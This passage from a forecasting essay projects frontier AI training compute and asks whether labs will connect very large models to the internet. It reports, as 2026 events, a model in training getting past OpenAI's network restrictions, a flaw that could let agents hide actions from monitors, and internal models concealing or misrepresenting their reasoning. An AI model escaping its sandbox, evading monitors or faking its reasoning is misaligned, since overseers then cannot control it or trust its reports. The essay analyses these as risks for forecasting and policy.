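That is 78 times GPT-4's compute. The figure falls to 43 times if the chips were busy for only 100 days, and could be about 155 times if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers throughout the six months. So Astra is probably the largest model with any public evidence of its size, and it has perhaps a one in three chance of being above the 2-OOM line. It also counts as a new base model, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes it as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model.

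PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If these are Blackwells, they could pass 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day training run, even at 30% utilisation.

Labs also have many more chips than a run of this size needs. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total computing power. The last column is calculated from these estimates, assuming that a 2-OOM run takes 650,000 H100s for 90 days.

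| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share needed for a 2-OOM run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 41% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 55% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 65% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 106% |

At the end of 2025, a 90-day run of this size would have taken more than a third of any lab's chips. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and another such year would cut the run's share of OpenAI's chips to 9%. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

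A single site may now be enough for a 2-OOM run. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July, which could complete such a run in about 53 days. Chinese developers are further from having such a site. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

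Even a long stall would delay the lower threshold only slightly. If Grok 4 really was still the largest model in October 2026 and growth then resumed at 4.6 times a year, the 2-OOM date would be September 2027, and the 5-OOM date would move from the end of 2030 to early 2032.

### The competition for chips inside a lab

A company with more chips may not do a larger training run, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI's demand for power, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used more of its compute for research and training than for serving customers in 2024, but the two were roughly even in 2025. Final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on compute for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

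GPT-5 is the clearest example of a lab choosing a smaller training run while its budget grew. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the smaller run to pressure from competitors and to OpenAI not yet knowing how to scale up reinforcement learning. Epoch therefore expected the next flagship to be larger than GPT-4.5, and the hardware behind Astra suggests that it was.

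*Slowdown After 2028* raises a more basic doubt about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Researchers had compared models before and after this training by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make models more reliable at things they could already do. If so, extra compute for it would soon stop being worthwhile, and labs would have less reason to build enormous clusters. The results are weak evidence about what labs can do now, because they come from early 2025 and fairly small amounts of training.

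Demand for inference could limit training even if larger models keep improving. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A lab that can't meet customer demand gives up revenue for every chip it moves to training. The lost revenue is unlikely to stop a 2-OOM run, but a 5-OOM run would need a large part of the world's chips for months.

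### Limits on growth to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* covers four physical limits on the size of a training run. The table has separate rows for power at one site and power across several sites.

| Limit | What might be available by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
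| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays between steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay. This is 100 times the 2-OOM line but a tenth of the 5-OOM line. A run could reach the 5-OOM line by 2030 only if distributed power were near the top of its range.

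Epoch expects power to be the first limit on larger training runs. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required about 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 GW, because Epoch expects chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. A 5-OOM run in 2030 would need ten times as much, around 60 GW, or an eighth of average US power generation in 2023.

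Adding that much power takes years. Epoch assumes that new gas or solar supply takes three to five years from the decision to build it, and the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five. A nine-month training run that ends in December 2030 has to start by that spring, so its developer would need to commit to the power by early 2027.

Chips pose a similar problem. At 40% utilisation, a nine-month run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP needs about 217 million H100s. The industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest site on Epoch's list for early 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million, enough for about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold each year since August 2024. If that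 growth continued after Hyperion, one site could do a 5-OOM run from about mid-2031, provided the developer used the whole site for one model.

Data looks less restrictive, although *Slowdown After 2028* gives reasons for concern. Mixture-of-experts models need more text than older designs. At the essay's figure of 240 tokens per active parameter, a 5-OOM run would need about 9 quadrillion tokens, taking compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. That is in the upper half of Epoch's range for 2030, which includes images, video and repeated text. The essay casts doubt on whether a lab could repeat text often enough to train a model well even at 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because the model produces its own attempts to learn from.

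Latency limits the size of training runs because a larger model has more steps that must happen in order, and adding chips doesn't speed up each step. Developers can process more text at each step, but only up to a point. The low end of Epoch's range is just above the 5-OOM line, so latency shouldn't prevent a run of that size, though it would make much larger runs difficult.

Longer training runs have made it easier to increase training compute, but runs can't keep getting longer. Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year, according to Epoch AI. A lab planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. Epoch expects runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Unless developers then buy chips faster, compute growth would drop from 4.6 times a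 year to about 3.3, and the 5-OOM date would slip by a year to the end of 2031.

#### Who would pay

Money is the main limit on passing the 5-OOM threshold, since a company with enough of it could build power stations and order chips years ahead. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1% of world GDP.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI compute to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks would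 be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

There are already some signs that growth is slowing. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. By October, it estimated that the capacity companies add each quarter was doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The two measures differ, but the total can't keep growing faster than the additions for long. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, which may just be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

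Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, is more optimistic. It argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy will probably continue until 2030. The most credible reasons growth might not continue are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers build AI, such as automating much of the research.

### After 2030

If the largest run doesn't reach 5 OOMs by 2030, the answer for 2040 depends on how large it is when spending stops climbing and how quickly it grows after that.

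*Slowdown After 2028* makes the most careful case for a long wait. It estimates that the cost of the leading training system was growing 2.35-fold each year. At that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which it considers barely plausible, and a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which it considers implausible unless AI has transformed the economy by then. After the 2028 system, which could train a model of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold each year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

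The $140 billion system looks more affordable now than it did in spring 2025, because it would take about a seventh of one year's worldwide spending at the 2026 rate. The $770 billion system would still take most of a year's spending.

Commenters on the essay disputed the 1.4-fold rate. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make chips much cheaper. The author replied that eliminating the margins would shorten the 22 years by at most 2.8. Another commenter calculated 1.56-fold annual growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and each chip improving 1.2-fold. Epoch's median scenario happens to give the same rate after 2030, with spending up 20% a year and price-performance up 30%.

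The table applies these rates to the 5-OOM threshold. The Epoch rows use the cluster costs from Epoch's three scenarios and hold run length fixed after 2030.

| Path | 5 OOMs reached |
|---|---|
| Epoch's aggressive cluster, then 1.69-fold growth | Mid-2031 |
| 4.6-fold growth until the start of 2030, then 1.56-fold | Spring 2033 |
| Epoch's median cluster, then 1.56-fold growth | 2035 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, then 1.56-fold growth | About 2037 |
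| 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, then 1.4-fold growth | Mid-2039 to 2040 |
| Epoch's conservative cluster, then 1.3-fold growth | 2046 |

These dates are calculations, not published forecasts. Only the conservative path clearly misses the 2040 deadline. The path above it is so close that whether it meets the deadline could depend on how "by 2040" is read.

Power gives a rough check on this. Suppose a lab does a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 with 6 GW, as Epoch thinks feasible, and no later run gets more power. Chips have delivered about 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year since 2010. Ten more years at that pace would be a 12-fold improvement, enough for 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP from the same 6 GW. A lab could therefore train a 5-OOM model by 2040 without more than 6 GW, but only if chips keep improving at that pace and the company still wants its largest run to be as big as possible.

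The second condition could fail if algorithms become good enough that a 4-OOM model does everything customers will pay for. A lab might then spend its extra chips on inference and never train a 5-OOM model. The trends in the table can't rule this out, because they come from a period when larger models almost always sold better.

### Forecasts from panels and prediction platforms

Published forecasts of the largest training run mostly stop at 2030. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) will be resolved sooner. The question opened on 17 September 2025, and forecasters give separate probabilities that American and other developers will train a model using at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. RAND will rely on developers' own statements or, if there are none, on Epoch's estimates, regardless of the confidence label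 Epoch gives them.

The RAND threshold is half of item 3's 2-OOM line, so a yes to RAND's question wouldn't settle item 3. Both are hard to resolve if a developer publishes nothing. RAND's question then depends on an estimate from Epoch, which may not have enough information to make one. Astra could already resolve RAND's question, since most of the assumptions above put it over 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch publishes an estimate that high, the answer will be yes as of 3 September 2026.

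In October 2024, the median forecast for 2030 on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, with the middle half of the forecasters' distribution between 7 million and 1.1 billion. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Metaculus forecast for 2030 | FLOP | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
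| Lower quartile | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Median | 6 × 10^27 | 2.5 |
| Upper quartile | 9.5 × 10^28 | 3.7 |

Interpolated on a log scale, these forecasters' predictions imply about a 62% chance of 2 OOMs by the end of 2030 and well under a 25% chance of 5 OOMs. The 62% now looks too low. Nine months after these forecasts, Grok 4 had nearly reached their lower quartile for 2030, and Astra may have passed it by a factor of two or three. Their doubts about 5 OOMs have held up better and fit Epoch's analysis of power and chips. Metaculus closed the question to new forecasts in March 2025, so the forecasters could not update on most of this evidence.

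Metaculus annulled another question, which can happen when the answer depends on a government. *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was about whether officials would find that a model had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026, and its 31 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Epoch estimates that xAI passed that level in February 2025, so the forecasters may well have been right about the models, even though they never received a score.

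There are almost no forecasts for 2040. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) stays open until 2123, but it has no established forecast for 2040 to compare with the dates above. A June 2026 list from Metaculus includes a question that names 2040, about AI models that someone has copied out of their developer's control. It shows a 99.4% chance that such a model will have used more than "10e32" FLOP. Even the lower reading of that notation, 10^32, is 50 times the 5-OOM line and at the top of Epoch's range for the latency limit, so this forecast deserves almost no weight.

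## What could keep a large model off the internet

If the projections of training compute are roughly right, several companies will have models above the 2-OOM line before 2030, and at least one may pass the 5-OOM line by 2040. Item 3 would then resolve as no only if every developer with such a model kept it offline until the deadline. Laws, company rules or developers' fear of their own models could lead to that, but each would have to outweigh strong reasons to connect.

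### Why developers connect their models

Between 2021 and 2024, developers connected models to the internet mostly to make their answers more accurate and current. By 2026 they were also selling agents that can't work without it. Engadget describes many of OpenAI's recent models as meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for a user. People can still use a chatbot without search, even though some of its answers are outdated, but an agent that can't reach a shop or a calendar can't do most of what customers pay for.

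When OpenAI took its models offline for training, it built a saved copy of the web where, according to a company statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, models "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications". This is perhaps the best evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because it would have had little reason to pay for the copy if it planned to keep the finished models offline. Similarly, in October Anthropic was restricting live access in its internal tests while extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use, according to The Tribune.

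Competition adds to the pressure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Anthropic is now a listed company, and its shareholders may object if an expensive model earns nothing.

Scarce chips relieve this pressure a little. Demand for AI was growing faster than supply in 2026, so a lab that holds back its newest model can use the same chips to serve customers with an older one. It can't charge as much for the older model and may lose some customers, but it still earns money from the chips.

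Developers also want models to do research, which requires many of the tools human researchers use. Once OpenAI puts a model into internal use, employees can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure, according to a summary of OpenAI's November safety policy on the Chinese technology site ITHome. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk, and at that stage it relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

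A lab can benefit from a model it never sells. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, with the help of a research version of Claude that the company hadn't released. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking mathematics by computer, said they had verified the proof, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If internal models can produce results like this, labs have less commercial reason to release every large model, but no less reason to give one a search tool inside the company.

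### What the law requires

Legislators have mainly used training compute to decide which developers must assess and disclose risks. California's act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, calls for a written safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models that the EU act covers, has sections on loss of control, safety mitigations, security and reporting incidents to outsiders. Under requirements like these, the developer still decides whether a model gets web access.

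Technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. To help meet its commitments, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

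The evaluators may see connections that OpenAI hasn't announced, which could make item 3 easier to resolve under the loose reading, but they can't necessarily publish what they see. Apollo Research, another of the four, can't report what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

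A lawsuit could restrict a single company. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court might eventually limit what OpenAI does with its models, but its order wouldn't bind Google or xAI.

A ban would have to cover almost every developer to change the answer. An EU ban wouldn't be enough if an American company released the same model with web access in the US. A US ban would matter far more, since the models known to have passed the 1-OOM line by the end of 2025 all came from American companies. It still wouldn't cover Chinese developers, who are behind on data centres but have until 2040 to catch up. A ban with exceptions could also leave the answer at yes, for example if the US licensed one company to offer web access to hospitals.

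#### Proposals to slow development

The companies themselves have asked for more regulation. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers and the firms that host models to secure their systems. It also called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by labs and government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

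Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a later post. According to InfoCom, they proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set threshold, and the limits could change as safety techniques improved. They did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. Hours before the post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development.

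These proposals could affect item 3 without mentioning the internet. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Larger training runs usually lower perplexity, so a floor on it would indirectly cap training compute. Better algorithms also lower it, so the largest run allowed under a fixed floor would shrink over time. If every major country enforced such a limit, there might never be a 5-OOM model to connect.

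OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A serious accident seems more likely to lead to a strict law than a voluntary standard that companies agree on in calm conditions. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have already discussed what to do after a large AI incident that causes a public outcry, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026).

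### Company rules at the highest risk levels

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, with Critical at the top. In a survey response included in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI stated that a model at that level, or one expected to reach it, needs additional safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. The rule therefore covers training and staff use. But as OpenAI stated it, the rule doesn't require the company to disconnect the model from the internet, since a safeguard may be a filter or a monitor.

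OpenAI also wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached Critical ability in cybersecurity. It was still rewriting the document eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes its own rules can change them as a model approaches the top level, so forecasters shouldn't expect today's wording to still apply in 2030, let alone 2040.

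The highest risk level led OpenAI to isolate Astra more tightly in the lab but didn't stop the model from reaching customers. OpenAI required its strictest security for training and testing Astra, including network controls designed so that one compromised program or service couldn't open a route to the internet by itself. It also extended monitoring to any use of Astra with tools. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, 16 days after announcing these measures.

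Two other OpenAI documents fit this pattern. *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists limits on outgoing network traffic as one layer of protection, alongside access controls and monitoring. *Cybersecurity action plan* rejects both unrestricted release and confining advanced cyber abilities to a few chosen organisations. A company that holds both views will probably filter a dangerous model's connections and vary them by customer.

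In late September, OpenAI added a step before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. A failed safety case could stop one model at one lab for as long as that lab accepted the result.

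Anthropic has described its position in looser terms. A spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which leaves it free to decide case by case. If the top level of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's written framework attaches conditions to network access rather than forbidding it, the framework only delays a connection until the company believes it has met the conditions.

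### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first halted the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet in July, straight after the attack on Hugging Face. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

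Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work for customers continued during the pause.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped that run. It then suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference with tools would include an employee asking an unreleased model to search the web, so this was the closest OpenAI came to disconnecting its best models. The quoted wording doesn't make clear whether the pause also covered products that customers were already using. OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system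 further by attacking it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and inference the same day, according to OpenAI's own statement. This was 11 days after the incident. The wider suspension lasted less than 11 days because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run. The ban on live internet access during training continued.

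OpenAI may find it hard to lift that ban, because doing so depends on monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people watching. If this gets worse as models improve, the conditions for reconnecting models during training will be harder to meet for the very large models at the bottom of the grid than for those of 2026.

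Anthropic's restrictions on its evaluations have no fixed end either. It announced them in October and intended to keep them until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. In tests, its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour blocked every case it already knew about, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since the next failure may look different. In November the company called the suspension of some internet-connected tests temporary, according to Exame.

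Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reported that the company told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any safety incident. Its spokesperson told Mills that the delay allowed for more security work. A planned delay like this is somewhat better evidence of caution than a halt after an accident, because the company was not responding to public embarrassment.

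#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back to have more time to meet its safety criteria. Its November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, groups this decision with the pauses in training.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work and for use in other companies' products. If Astra replaced the shelved version, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on which day in October it had intended to release that version. Astra and the shelved version may share a base model. If they do, the cancellation would not lower a count of large base models connected to the internet, as long as OpenAI connected one of the two versions.

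### Delays, limited releases and disconnection

Whether a precaution changes the answer to item 3 depends on what the developer does afterwards. The table assumes that the model is large enough and that no other lab has connected such a model to the internet.

| What the developer does | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Delays training or release by a few weeks, then connects the model | Yes, unless the deadline falls during the delay | Yes, unless the deadline falls during the delay |
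| Trains the model offline and releases it with live web access | Yes | Yes |
| Releases it with live web access to selected customers only | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels one version and releases its successor with live access | Yes, through the successor | Yes, through the successor |
| Never releases it, but lets staff use it on the web | No | Yes |
| Releases it with access to a stored search index only | No | Yes |
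| Keeps it offline in training, testing, staff use and release | No | No |

A short delay would rarely change whether the first qualifying connection happens before a forecast's deadline. Suppose the connection would otherwise come in the two years before the deadline, with every day equally likely. A six-week delay would push it past the deadline only if it had been due in the last six weeks, a chance of 42 in 730, or about 6%. Even then, the outcome would change only if no other lab connected a large enough model before the deadline.

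The fifth row deserves the most attention because people inside the companies are discussing it. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Exame noted that neither company had announced such a decision, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the week before.

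If labs kept their largest models internal, the strict and loose readings would give different answers. OpenAI's November policy already lets employees give internal models wider access to the internet, so a model that is too dangerous to sell could still go online. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

As a middle option, a company could keep its most capable models internal and let outsiders benefit from them through particular products for science, mathematics or business. This case would be awkward to judge. The strict reading is satisfied if customers can send the model tasks and it searches the live web to answer them, even if OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't describe this as releasing the model, but not if the company only publishes the model's results.

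### What the pauses say about commercial pressure

Much of what happened in 2026 fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that commercial pressure pushes labs to connect their models. OpenAI kept working on products during the August pause, began releasing Astra within weeks of deciding it might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, and replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by mid-November. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. When Bonta announced California's lawsuit, he accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, although he is the company's opponent in court.

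Even so, both companies made real sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in about three months, built a substitute for the web and held back a flagship product. Anthropic delayed a new generation of models and accepted less realistic tests. These cases show that a leading lab can stop for a fortnight despite competition, which someone could have disputed before 2026.

But the two sides are mostly talking about different stages. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted web access during training and testing, when customers aren't paying for it, and kept building products that depend on it. The commercial view predicts this, but so does a purely technical explanation, in which a model is least predictable before it finishes safety training and safer to connect afterwards. The 2026 record therefore doesn't support one explanation over the other.

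A better test would be a case where a developer kept a finished model off the web for a year or more on safety grounds, even though customers wanted it connected and competitors sold connected models. The closest case is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which lasted only weeks. Claude went without built-in search for two years, which is long enough, but safety was probably only part of the reason.

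I think one lab's caution is therefore a weak reason to expect models at 2 OOMs to stay off the internet. Five companies already had most or all of the chips they needed for that scale by the end of 2025. Each would have to hold back for years while watching the others for the first sign of a release. OpenAI acknowledged how hard it is to hold back alone when it called for common standards.

At 5 OOMs, a model is more likely to be kept off the internet. Perhaps only one or two companies will be able to afford such a model at first, so for a year or more a single decision could determine whether any model of that scale is connected. The model would also be far more capable than anything OpenAI struggled to contain in 2026, and governments would be more likely to intervene. But its owner would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the chips and would need to earn that back.

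## Working out the probabilities and the expected number of cases

To estimate how often developers have connected their largest models to the internet, we count sixteen models from 2021 to 2025 that were, or may have been, *frontier-scale*. A model is frontier-scale if its training run was within a factor of ten of the largest at the time.

Five of the cases date from 2021 and 2022: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, LaMDA, Sparrow and the largest version of BlenderBot 3. For 2023 and 2024, a simple test is whether Epoch AI lists the model as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 meet this threshold, while the first Grok and the Llama 2 model behind Meta AI don't. After Grok 3, the threshold rises to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cases for 2025 are Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. o3 and GPT-5 may also have been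 large enough to count.

Each model counts once, even if it appeared in several products. OpenAI never disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch's list has no figures for them, so the "known sizes" columns omit them.

| Models from | Strict reading | Loose reading | Strict, known sizes | Loose, known sizes | Median wait, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | About 5 months (one model) |
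| 2023–2024 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | None |
| 2025 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | None |

GPT-3.5 was the only early model that met the strict reading, in the spring of 2023, because WebGPT was only for research. If research systems count, 2 of the 5 models in the first period had live access, or 40%. Among the models that developers connected, the median wait from release to connection under the loose reading was about two months in the first period and zero after that.

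The other "no" cases have different causes. OpenAI launched o1 without browsing because the product was unfinished, and it may have added browsing later. Claude Opus 4 had web search, but Anthropic's search may not open live pages. Behemoth doesn't seem to have been released. None of the three involved a lab deciding that a finished model was too dangerous to connect.

One or two models in each period can change these percentages substantially. Leaving out models of unknown size raises the strict share for 2023–2024 from 75% to 100% and lowers it for 2025 from 71% to 60%.

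The larger problem is the models nobody has checked. Epoch's list, from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and there is good evidence of a web connection for only eight of them. Counting only those eight gives a rate of 24%, which is certainly too low, because it treats Google's Gemini models and GPT-4 Turbo as offline when nobody has looked up their launch pages. Three of the 33 are video generators, which have little use for a browser. Epoch also found 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out being above it. A proper base rate would need a launch date, a connection date and a level of access for all of these models. It would still miss models that no developer announced, since Epoch searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads.

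### The rule of succession

When something has happened every time so far, the raw share is 100%, which is too confident for a forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction known as the *rule of succession*. If an event happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. If developers had connected 12 of 12 past models, the chance that they would connect the next one would be 13/14, or 93%.

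The formula assumes that every trial is independent and has the same unknown probability of success, but neither is true of AI labs. They copy one another's products, so 12 connections might reflect only three or four separate decisions. Three successes in three trials would lower the estimate to 4/5, or 80%. The estimate also falls if labs have kept unannounced models offline. With three such models, the record would be 12 connections in 15 trials, and the formula would give 13/17, or 76%.

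The assumption causes larger errors when the forecast covers several future models. Starting from 12 of 12, the same reasoning gives a chance of about 1 in 1.1 million that developers connect none of the next ten models. But a single law could keep all ten offline, and such a law is more likely than that. Past cases help estimate what a lab will do with its next product under current conditions, but not how likely those conditions are to change.

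### Three factors

It helps to split item 3 into three parts:

P(yes) = P(a lab trains a large enough model by the date) × P(at least one developer connects one, given that such models exist) × P(the council can establish this, given that it happened)

Multiplying the first two factors gives the chance that the event happens, and the third converts this into the chance of a yes ruling. Several other questions in the *Long list of AI questions* match these factors. One is about the size of the largest training run on 1 January 2030, 2035 and 2040, which is relevant to training. Another is whether the US, UK, China and the EU will all have signed a treaty restricting AI development by 2030, 2035 or 2040, which could stop connections everywhere. A third is whether the US or EU will require leading labs to report their compute, which would make size much easier to establish. Good forecasts for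 these questions would provide most of the inputs for item 3.

The connection factor depends heavily on the number of models. Suppose there are ten models, each with an 80% chance of being connected, and labs decide independently. The chance that all ten stay offline is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If labs were reluctant and the chance was only 30% per model, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one of the ten was connected.

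Now add a 5% chance of a ban or pause that binds every lab until the deadline.

| Models above the line | At least one connected, if labs decide independently | With a 5% chance of a universal ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.99999% | 95% |

Once there are about three models, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of a universal ban. Whether Anthropic is more careful than xAI therefore hardly affects the forecast for item 3, unless only one or two labs can train a model that large. The pauses of 2026 were far from a universal ban, since each affected only one company.

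### 2 OOMs by 2030

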